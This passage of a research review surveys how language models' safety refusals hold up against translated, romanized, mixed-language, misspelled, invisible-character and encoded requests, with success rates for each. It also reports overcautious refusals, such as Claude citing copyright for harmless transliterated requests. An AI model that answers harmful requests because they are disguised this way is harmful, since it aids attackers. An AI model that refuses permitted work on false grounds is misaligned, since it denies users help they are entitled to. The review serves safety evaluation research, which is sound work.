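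Conversations with several turns can also draw out harmful answers outside English. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations in which people had led models to give harmful answers. The success rate in English ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o mini. Rates were nearly as high in Afrikaans but clearly lower in Zulu and Xhosa, where the models also produced more irrelevant text and gibberish.

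### What developers and governments report

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The paper reports that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and that where it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource ones. This is some of the most direct support available for the claim that safety training does not cover low-resource languages, but it is a general statement without figures for any company or model.

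The Frontier Model Forum also says that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, and that tests for the most dangerous capabilities are especially concentrated in English. The brief does not give refusal rates for models made by the Forum's members.

Tests of commercial products are hard to interpret because a company may run separate classifiers that block harmful requests or answers. A low rate of harmful answers in Bengali could come from the model's safety training, from a classifier or from both, and only the effect of the training would be evidence that safety training generalizes. Developers can test the two separately, but outside researchers usually can't.

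*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest test by public bodies, a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. It used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and jailbreaking, and native speakers validated the translations.

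People judged an answer acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. Other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, tended to score slightly below English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest category. Some of the gap between languages may come from irrelevant answers rather than harmful ones. The institutes found more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

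The exercise tested only two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and its report does not identify which results belong to which model. The exercise is also older than the report's publication date suggests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covered it in February 2025. Vij and colleagues say the main purpose was to develop a common method and the safety results are only indicative. The exercise is therefore more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence about current commercial models.

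### Translation errors

A bad translation can distort the results in either direction. If it makes a harmful request innocent, the model may answer it, and a careless judge could count that as a failure to refuse. If it garbles the request, the model may produce nonsense and look safer than it is.

When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones, the average rate of harmful answers rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%. This suggests that machine translation was not responsible for the gap they found, at least in languages that Google Translate handles fairly well.

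Marx and Dunaiski argue that translation quality is critical in less well-supported languages. They asked native speakers to correct the opening message of each multi-turn conversation and then continue it themselves. Success rates rose from 49.1% to 61.7% in Zulu and from 45.7% to 58.0% in Xhosa. But they also rose from 72.7% to 88.1% in English, which needed no translation. Unlike a fixed script, people can adapt to a model's replies, which may explain most of the increase in every language.

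Researchers sometimes discard poor translations, which can leave an unrepresentative sample of requests. Marx and Dunaiski translated each request back into English and kept it only if the back-translation's similarity to the original was more than one standard deviation above the average on all three of their measures. This left 47 of more than 300 requests, presumably the easiest to translate and perhaps also the easiest to recognize as harmful.

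Even accurate translations can be unnatural. Vij and colleagues point out that leaving English names in translated prompts creates mixed-language text, which may itself affect the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes a separate problem: if English test questions have leaked into a model's training data, their translations are indirectly compromised too.

### Errors in judging answers

Automated judges are language models too, and may be less accurate in the languages where the tested model is weakest. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in both English and Telugu. The judge flags all of these as harmful, but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers in English and 10% in Telugu.

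- English: 5% + (95% × 1%) = about 6%.
- Telugu: 5% + (95% × 10%) = 14.5%.

The test would report that harmful answers are more than twice as common in Telugu, although the model behaves identically in both languages.

Automated judges are not necessarily least accurate in low-resource languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in the institutes' joint exercise, they differed most from people in Japanese and Telugu. Native speakers checked 100 labels for Atil and colleagues in each language except Swahili, and agreement ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English (on a scale where 1 is perfect).

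Counting refusals by keyword is even riskier. Vij and colleagues report that models' refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid saying no directly, which would be impolite. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, some answers began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. A keyword search could miss the polite refusals and mistake the warnings for refusals.

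The definition of a successful attack matters most for weak models. In Deng and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 Chat gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the Bengali requests, compared with 12.7% for GPT-4. But 40.6% of Llama 2 Chat's answers were irrelevant or incoherent, and the model would look dangerous if those counted as successful attacks.

One way to avoid these problems is to have the model write nothing. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, gave six open models a user's opinion in 38 languages, along with two prepared replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. They calculated how probable the model considered each reply y, given the prompt x, averaging over the reply's N tokens so that its length would not matter:

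score = (1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y)

The reply with the higher score counted as the model's choice. All six models chose agreement more often in languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese than in high-resource languages, by 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points.

This method needs no judge, but it measures agreement with the user rather than refusal. The gap for Qwen2.5 7B was about as large on neutral topics (18.2 points) as on dangerous ones (19.8 points), which suggests a general weakness in these languages rather than a specific loss of safety training. In a language that a model handles poorly, its preference between two replies may depend on which one contains more familiar words.

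### Harms that translated tests miss

Translated tests cover the same topics as their English originals. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) consider this a main weakness of the field. They reviewed 50 studies and concluded that translated English benchmarks poorly represent harms rooted in local culture. They found newer benchmarks with native-language prompts for Southeast Asia, South Asia and Kazakhstan, but few for African languages.

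In one cited example, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B told users in Hausa that toxic local products were safe for people. A refusal test would not catch this error, because the question is legitimate and the model should answer it correctly. Local conditions can also change how dangerous an answer is. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes a country with few controls on access to biological materials, where information that is low-risk elsewhere could meaningfully help an attacker.

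Lemofouet and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey in which Yong, Ermis and colleagues examined nearly 300 publications on language model safety and found a persistent and growing gap between research on English and on other languages. The 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues is a useful overview of this literature but is not always reliable on details. For example, they write that low-resource languages remained more vulnerable to the jailbreak methods that Atil and colleagues tested, but Atil and colleagues reported the opposite trend.

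## Safety tests on romanized and mixed-language requests

Most translated safety tests use one language per request, in its standard script, but many people don't write that way. As Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, young Arabic speakers often text in Arabizi because of their keyboards or because they are less practiced at writing Arabic. People write Bangla, which has roughly 250 million speakers, in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Lemofouet and colleagues call code-switching a common norm in African settings.

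*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare count of how often people romanize their messages to a real service. The team sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to a maternal-health nonprofit in India, written in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Overall, 56% were romanized, and the rate was 82% for Hindi, 73% for Telugu and 39% for Marathi. The team balanced the sample across languages and message lengths, so the share among all messages may differ.

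Pretraining corpora also contain plenty of incidental romanized text, according to *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of research on converting text between scripts. The survey notes that romanization can lose information, especially in Chinese, where many different characters share one Latin spelling.

Weak safeguards for romanized and mixed-language requests could affect someone who describes suicidal thoughts in romanized Urdu as well as someone trying to get around a refusal.

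### Refusals of romanized requests

In 2024, Al Ghanim and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both since superseded, on the 520 AdvBench requests. They compared Arabic script with two versions of Arabizi, one of which used digits for sounds that English lacks. They also tested formal transliteration, which has accented letters and is used mainly by learners, linguists and software developers. The Arabic word for "sweet" is "7lw" in Arabizi with digits and "ḥlū" in transliteration. The team sorted every answer by hand.

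| Model and written form | Direct refusal | Advice against the request | Translation only | Misunderstood | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Arabic script | 92.1% | 3.1% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with digits | 11.7% | 5.4% | 18.5% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without digits | 13.1% | 19.2% | 11.2% | 46.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, transliteration | 13.3% | 22.5% | 23.5% | 28.7% | 12.1% |
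| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabic script | 98.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi with digits | 34.8% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 52.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi without digits | 45.6% | 15.2% | 1.7% | 32.9% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, transliteration | 80.2% | 10.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4's direct refusals fell from 92.1% in Arabic script to 13.3% in transliteration, but its unsafe answers rose only from 2.5% to 12.1%. In most of the other cases, it advised against the request, translated it or misunderstood it. One model answered a question about making a bomb with information about an Egyptian desert called "the bomb". Native speakers rarely use the transliteration that produced the worst result. In Arabizi with digits, GPT-4's unsafe rate was only one percentage point higher than in Arabic script. When the newer open models in Bin Safi's tests, described earlier, stopped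 refusing Arabizi requests, they also mostly gave off-topic responses.

At least 14% of Claude's refusals of transliterated requests cited copyright, although the requests did not involve copyrighted material. Claude also cited copyright when it refused a transliterated request for a blog post encouraging friendship and love. A refusal rate can therefore overstate how often a model recognizes a dangerous request.

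Al Ghanim and colleagues also tried a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that told GPT-4 to convert unusual writing to its standard form before answering. Unsafe answers in transliteration fell from 12.1% to 0.8%, and misunderstandings fell from 28.7% to 15.6%. GPT-4 could evidently refuse many of these requests once it had interpreted them correctly.

*Minionese*, by Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (July 2026), covers far more languages. The team took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and gave each a harmless counterpart with similar wording. They then rewrote every pair in four ways for 18 languages:

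- Plain translation.
- Conversion to another script, which meant Latin letters for most languages and Cyrillic for Romance languages such as French.
- Code-switching, with part of an English request in the other language.
- Repeated machine translation, into the language, back into English and into the language again.

This produced 55,440 prompts for three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. A judge model then read the answers, translated into English where necessary, and any answer it did not classify as a refusal counted as a successful attack.

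Romanization had its largest effect on languages normally written in non-Latin scripts. The success rate of attacks on Llama was 99% in romanized Hindi and Korean and 97% in romanized Chinese. For some languages already written in Latin letters, the rate was zero. The table gives four cases where the published figures can be compared directly.

| Language and model | Plain translation | Romanized |
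|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 99% |
| Korean, Aya Expanse 8B | 14% | 98% |
| Yoruba, Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic, Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 0% |

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that a language's script determines how vulnerable it is to romanization. The Hindi and Korean results support this, but the 0% success rates are suspicious. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change little apart from accents, which seems unlikely to cut the attack success rate from 90% to 0%. A fault in preparing or scoring those prompts seems more likely than an improvement in safety.

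Russian on Qwen is also an exception, since *Minionese* reports a lower rate for romanized Russian than for English. The size of that difference is unreliable because the paper also reports Yoruba as 38 points below English and Scottish Gaelic as 44 points below, which can't both be right if the rates for those two languages are zero.

The 99% figure for Hindi is an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. Before scoring, the team removed answers that were very short, garbled or in an unexpected language, but it still counted fluent answers to the wrong question as successes. Such answers were common in the Arabizi tests. *Minionese* shows that these models largely stopped refusing romanized Hindi, but it does not show how often they gave useful help with a harmful request.

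Repeated machine translation also raised the success rate, from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama and from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya. These requests stayed in their usual scripts, so unusual wording can apparently weaken refusals too. The extra translation may also have made some requests less clear or less obviously harmful.

Ifebi and colleagues found that the models' internal signals still separated harmful from harmless requests translated into languages such as Hindi and Turkish, but these signals often aligned too weakly with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the separation faded in later layers. These findings come from plain translations, so they don't explain the results for romanized text.

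### Recognizing risk and answering requests in Bangla

Refusal tests alone don't show whether a model recognized the danger. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, October 2026) tested recognition and behavior separately, using the same prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixed form. Six models labeled 2,049 prompts as safe, offensive, harmful or severe, then answered the 1,351 unsafe prompts. Two judge models assessed the answers, and a third settled disagreements.

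The first three columns of figures show how often a model labeled an unsafe prompt safe. The last two show how often it complied, at least partly, with a harmful or severe request.

| Model | Labeled safe, Bangla script | Labeled safe, mixed | Labeled safe, romanized | Complied, Bangla script | Complied, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
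| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 24.3% | 29.6% |
| TigerLLM (specialized for Bangla) | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 21.9% |
| Average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 34.0% |

Romanization raised the average share of unsafe prompts labeled safe from 47.0% to 63.4%. The increase was under two percentage points for Gemma 4 and almost 39 for Command A+. The 47.0% baseline is harder to interpret because "unsafe" includes insults that don't ask for harmful help, and the datasets' safety labels came from rules applied to whole source categories. The increase is more informative because it compares the same prompts in different forms.

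Average compliance with harmful requests did not rise, however, because sharp drops in Command A+ and TigerLLM offset an increase in four models, from an average of 35.8% to 41.1%. Compliance probably dropped in those two models because they understood less. On prompts that were merely offensive and called for a safe, useful answer, Command A+'s rate of appropriate answers fell from 71.0% to 25.2%, and TigerLLM's fell from 75.8% to 32.8%.

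Across all unsafe prompts, the average share of appropriate responses dropped from 78.3% to 68.0%. This measure penalizes useless answers as well as harmful ones, so the drop can't be read as an equal rise in harmful help. The compliance rates also include responses that gave only slight help. Between 5% and 22% of responses to harmful and severe requests gave material or direct assistance, depending on the model and written form.

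The effect of romanization also varied by prompt source. It lowered the rate of appropriate responses by 19.3 percentage points on prompts from Deng and colleagues' multilingual dataset. On 108 prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, the rate was already low in Bangla script, at 53.9%, and romanization lowered it only to 53.1%. Models may handle local harms poorly in either script.

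Kabir and colleagues also tested three existing guard models, which screen requests before they reach the main model. When prompts were in romanized Bangla instead of Bangla script, the share of unsafe prompts let through rose from 32.7% to 60.4% for PolyGuard and from 30.3% to 62.9% for IndicGuard. Llama Guard 3's share fell from 57.3% to 51.8%, but its share in Bangla script had been the highest of the three.

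The team then trained its own classifier, also called BanglaShield, which has only 237 million parameters. It missed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form. The team also trained versions on one form at a time. The scores below are macro-F1, the average performance across the four labels on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test prompts | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
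|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Learning to recognize harm in Bangla script carried over poorly to romanized Bangla, and vice versa, even though the underlying model's pretraining had included pairs of original and romanized text. This is good evidence that safety examples in one script may not be enough, at least for a small classifier trained on about 7,000 prompts. A much larger chat model might transfer more of what it learns from one script to the other.

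The 1.0% figure probably overstates how well the classifier would work in use. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 came from product reviews that the team had turned into customer-service requests using fixed templates. The classifier had trained on prompts from the same six sources as the test, so it could have learned to recognize those templates. The other systems had not trained on these sources. Software produced all the romanized text and nobody checked it, so it may be more regular than what people type.

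### The contrary result in IndicJR

In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found that romanization made models appear safer. They tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and reported an average "jailbreak success rate" of 75.5% in each language's own script, 41.6% in romanized text and 48.8% in text that alternated between the two by line. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, most of all in Urdu.

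For these figures, the researchers took harmless tasks from Wikipedia text and surrounded them with wording typical of jailbreaks, such as instructions to ignore earlier rules. The model had to state whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and "comply" counted as a successful jailbreak. The lower rate for romanized text therefore means that models agreed to harmless tasks less often. Answers that broke the required format counted as abstentions, which could also lower the rate.

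Requiring models to state a decision itself caused many refusals. In that format, GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless tasks even without any jailbreak wording, but it refused none when it could answer freely. *IndicJR* also contains openly harmful requests, but its comparison of scripts doesn't use them. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri mention one harmful Odia request that models often refused in romanized form, while several answered it unsafely in Odia script, but one request can't establish a pattern. Their main result is compatible with the other studies, because a model that struggles with romanized text may both miss harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

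### Requests that mix languages

In *Minionese*, code-switching stayed effective across resource levels more consistently than any other kind of rewriting. Among the lowest-resource languages, success rates for Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní were 82%, 85% and 46% on Llama, and 62%, 62% and 42% on Aya. Lemofouet and colleagues cite similar results on older models from Song and colleagues, in which mixing languages within a prompt got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67.23% of the time and GPT-4's 40.34%.

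The mixed requests in *Minionese* keep the English sentence and translate only the words that make it harmful, without adjusting the grammar, so they don't much resemble everyday code-switching. A model that couldn't interpret the translated words, in Zulu for example, would have only the harmless English part to work from and might write something innocent. That answer would still count as a successful attack, which could partly explain why code-switching worked even in languages these models handle poorly.

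Mixing had much less effect in the Bangla tests. Kabir and colleagues replaced an average of about 40% of the words in each prompt with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The average share of unsafe prompts labeled safe rose only from 47.0% to 49.1%, and the choice of language made little difference. They chose the words to replace at random, so the harmful ones often stayed in Bangla. The mixed prompts also did not reproduce the grammar of natural code-switching.

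*Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) asked seven models whether each of 400 messages contained a safety risk. Each message was written in English, in romanized Urdu and in a mixture of the two, and three bilingual speakers had checked the sentences. The messages express suicidal thoughts, distress, threats or manipulation. One example of passive suicidal thinking is "I feel like I am just waiting rather than living."

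All seven models did worse on such messages in mixed text than in romanized Urdu alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized 81% of them in English, 53% in romanized Urdu and 30% in mixed text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized 91%, 77% and 59%. GPT-4o mini varied much less, at 96%, 96% and 89%. Although these models handled English well, the English words in a mixed message did not make it easier to assess.

The pattern was less consistent when all four categories were combined. Jamil and Rafi say that recognition was always best in English, but in their figures GPT-4o mini improved from 72% in English to 80% in romanized Urdu. GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Grok also did slightly better in romanized Urdu. Jamil and Rafi included no harmless messages, so the test did not measure false alarms. Some messages were only mildly worrying, such as one about a person who dismisses disagreement as unnecessary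 drama. The large drops on suicidal messages are more persuasive than the overall averages.

In *Unseen Harm* (August 2026), Kara-Isitt and Khosla tested five models as content moderators on hate speech datasets that included Urdu script, romanized Urdu and mixed Urdu and English. They compared each model's label for the original text with its label for an English translation. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of labels changed, depending on the model. In 2.4% to 9.9% of cases, the model flagged the translation as harmful but labeled the original as normal. Most changes were of other kinds, and the translation itself may have caused some.

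### Romanized messages to a health service

Khullar and colleagues also tested how well eight models could triage the nonprofit's messages about pregnancy and newborn care. Each model labeled each message an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge, and the team compared these labels with human ones. Every model scored lowest on romanized messages, with an average drop of 8.6%. GPT-4o's weighted F1 score was 78.5 on messages in native scripts and 75.9 on romanized ones, while Qwen3-80B's scores were 78.2 and 70.5.

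People who use different scripts may write about different problems. To control for this, the team also had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into both scripts of each language. Romanized versions scored 5.4 points lower on average, which shows that the script itself affects scores. Converting the real romanized messages to native scripts before triage also raised scores, to 80.1 for GPT-4o and 78.0 for Qwen3-80B.

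Averages for the four strongest models show which errors became more common on the real messages.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
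| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The most dangerous error, labeling an emergency a non-emergency, became less common with romanized messages. Models more often reported that they lacked information instead. That might do little harm if it leads to a quick follow-up question, but it could delay urgent care if the message waits in a queue.

To see whether the models had understood the messages, the team collected Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out its answer. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each trace showed adequate understanding. In Hindi, the model appeared to understand the message in 72.6% of its errors on real romanized messages. The share was 26.1% in Telugu, 19.4% in Kannada and about 45% across all six languages.

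In the controlled test, romanized versions of prompts scored nearly four points lower even when GPT-5.1 judged that the model had understood both versions. This suggests that the model can understand the symptoms and still choose the wrong label. The evidence is indirect because a reasoning trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and another model had to interpret the trace.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra triage errors at this one nonprofit. They start with the 41 million patients and caregivers its programs have reached since 2014, take 56% as the share who write in romanized text (about 23 million), and apply the 8.6% penalty. This assumes that all 41 million would message an automated triage system and that the balanced sample represents how they write. They also treat a difference in average scores as an error rate, although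 the gap for GPT-4o was under three points. The study tested the models only on past messages, not in triage of real patients.

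## Safety tests on damaged or disguised characters

People choose to romanize their language or mix it with another. Text can also change by accident, through typing errors, missing diacritics, faulty scans or the encoding errors that produce mojibake. Some people disguise a request by putting it into a cipher or replacing its characters with others.

Safety researchers have mostly studied deliberately disguised text. A few have measured how often models refuse misspelled requests, but no published study appears to measure how often they refuse harmful requests that contain mojibake, legacy encodings, missing diacritics or real scanning errors. Studies of accidental damage usually test whether models can still do ordinary tasks, and even these are fairly new. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found only a few papers that test large language models on misspellings,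 all of which report a drop in performance.

### How well models read damaged text

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, gave models grade-school math problems and damaged the text in three ways:

- Typing errors: each affected word had one letter deleted, one replaced, two swapped and one inserted.
- Shuffling: the letters of each affected word appeared in random order.
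- Invisible characters: extra characters that do not show on screen followed each visible one.

The table gives the share of problems that four models solved.

| Damage | DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 30B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Typing errors, 30% of words | 74.8% | 50.3% | 48.2% | 62.5% |
| Typing errors, all words | 16.0% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
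| Shuffling, 30% of words | 91.9% | 85.7% | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| Shuffling, all words | 90.4% | 71.6% | 40.7% | 35.8% |
| One invisible character per visible one | 88.5% | 66.3% | 43.4% | 10.0% |
| Three invisible characters per visible one | 70.6% | 19.9% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek solved 90.4% of the problems with the letters in every word shuffled, which a person can hardly read, but only 16.0% with four typing errors in every word. Shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, while typing errors remove or replace some. Four errors per word is also far more than most people make. No kind of error lowered accuracy by more than 40% when applied alone.

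The scores may overstate how much the models could read. The problems have been public since 2021, and the typing errors and shuffling did not change digits or very short words, so a model might recognize a problem from its numbers and a few legible words.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better, but their results include exceptions. With typing errors in 30% of words, Qwen3 32B solved 62.0% of the problems, far more than the 235-billion-parameter version. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors on the keyboard layouts of several languages and also found that larger models are not always more robust.

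Damaging the text breaks words into unusual tokens, but this seems to explain little of the loss in accuracy. When Zhuo and colleagues split undamaged problems into single characters, Qwen3 30B still solved 91.4% of them. Accuracy fell sharply only in very small models, such as Qwen3 0.6B, which dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%.

The team proposes that models remove noise in two ways, the explicit one being to write out a clean version of the problem before solving it. When the text had one invisible character per visible one, Qwen3 30B did this in 67.3% of its answers. It solved 93% of the problems it rewrote correctly, 28% of those it rewrote with mistakes, and 33% of those it did not rewrite. Telling the model to clean the text before solving the problem raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. Rewriting barely helped with typing errors, presumably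 because it cannot restore missing letters.

Bin Safi tested models on rewritten requests, including some in Leetspeak (digits and symbols in place of letters). Asking the models to decode the text first restored refusals when the decoding was accurate.

The implicit way happens inside the model as it processes the text. When Qwen3 30B rewrote a problem, it produced whole words without spelling them out, so it must already have identified them. In Qwen3 14B, some attention heads (components that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one) focused mainly on the visible characters. Zhuo and colleagues did not establish how this process works, but they found it fragile. Placing a long, irrelevant story before each problem made little difference in clean text, but when both the story and the problem contained invisible characters, Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2%.

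Missing diacritics can also change how a model interprets a text. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) removed them from Vietnamese text, and between 12% and 28% of three classifiers' predictions changed from correct to wrong. The study also replaced không ("not") with informal spellings such as "ko", and the share of sentence pairs that one classifier labeled contradictory fell by 21 percentage points. A chatbot that missed a "not" could confuse a question about avoiding harm with one about causing it, although the study did not test refusals.

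### Refusal of misspelled requests

More than 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar, according to research cited in *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026). The paper mainly studies detectors that read a model's activations, but it includes the closest thing to a test of refusal under ordinary typing errors. The test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each prompt came in a clean version, one with about three small errors, and one with a mistyped letter in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each model's answers to the clean and mistyped versions.

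In 294 comparisons on harmful prompts, typing errors changed the decision to refuse in 27 cases (9.2%), 15 toward compliance and 12 toward refusal. The errors therefore made refusals less predictable but not much rarer. Most of the changes toward compliance came with the heavier errors. For heavier errors, the paper reports rates of change toward compliance of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. Those rates would amount to about 22 prompts, more than the 15 counted in total, so they probably include changes in both directions.

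Some of these changes are mild. Llama flatly refused a request about breaking into the Pentagon. When the request was full of typing errors, the model still declined but described security measures in general terms.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested eight models, all since superseded, on 440 unsafe requests with misspellings added. The misspellings changed the share of requests that a model fulfilled by −2 to +12 percentage points, with an average of about +3. Phrasing the same requests in technical language raised it by 8 to 19 points. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported increases of up to 11 to 21 points from random character changes, but they made 25 attempts per request, so their figures don't apply to a single mistyped message.

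The evidence on how scanning errors affect safety training is only indirect. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) used real scanning errors in English, French and German, but it tested question answering, not safety. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) found that hard-to-read images of text weakened refusal in models that accept images, but it did not test text files containing the wrong letters that scanning software produces.

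### Ciphers and disguised characters

A model that can decode a cipher can fail by producing harmful text or by refusing a harmless task. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) measured both failures in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* They used nine methods to encode 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful requests and the openings of 100 harmful answers, then asked five models from 2024 to decode them. They did not ask the models to carry out the requests.

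Maskey and colleagues consider it excessive to refuse to decode a harmful request, because decoding doesn't help anyone carry it out. Decoding a harmful answer, on the other hand, produces harmful text, so a safe model should decline. They inferred refusals from two drops in decoding accuracy:

refusal gap = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful requests

output gap = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful answers

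By this standard, an ideal model has a small refusal gap and a large output gap. The table shows how often three models decoded a text exactly, averaged over the four simplest methods. The other two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, could decode very little.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Refusal gap | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% | 25 points | 20 points |
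| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% | 6 points | 1 point |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% | 17 points | 18 points |

None of the three models came close to the ideal. Claude often failed to decode harmful requests, which the study counts as refusing too much. GPT-4o decoded harmful answers almost as readily as harmless texts, which the study counts as unsafe output.

But a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model refused. With one method, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% on harmless texts to 64% on harmful requests, and its score for partial overlap fell from 100 to 65, which is the pattern outright refusals would produce. With another method, exact matches fell from 90% to 58% but overlap only from 98 to 89, so Claude was still decoding most of the text but getting a few words wrong. Maskey and colleagues interpret these near misses as a sign that safety training suppresses exact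 reproduction of harmful content, but ordinary decoding errors on less common words would look the same.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) avoided this problem by labeling every answer as harmful, safe, a failure to understand, or impossible to classify. The study tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful English requests, in plain text and six altered forms. Five of the seven forms are shown here.

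| Form of the request | Harmful answer | Safe answer | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters and emoji | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Leetspeak and emoji | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Encoded text | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

On average, no disguise increased harmful answers. Encoding nearly eliminated them, but mostly because the models could not read the requests. Of the 343 requests that had received a harmful answer in plain text, 299 were misunderstood when encoded and only 34 received a safe answer. Mistral 7B answered an encoded request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. A test that counted only harmful answers would have counted these misunderstandings as an improvement in safety.

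The averages depend heavily on Mistral 7B, which gave 85% of all the harmful answers. It already complied with 91% of the plain requests, so disguising them could not raise its compliance much. Maddula also tested no harmless requests, so the study cannot show whether the models had more trouble with harmful text than with altered text in general.

More capable models can decode more, which may expose them to requests that weaker models can't read. In *SORRY-Bench*, encoding reduced the share of unsafe requests that seven of the eight models fulfilled. GPT-4o was the exception, with increases of 12 and 16 points for two of the four encodings. Similarly, *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (2024) found that, among 15 models, those that understood the altered text better also complied more often. These models are all old now, and developers have had time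 to add well-known ciphers to their safety training.

### Harmless requests in garbled text

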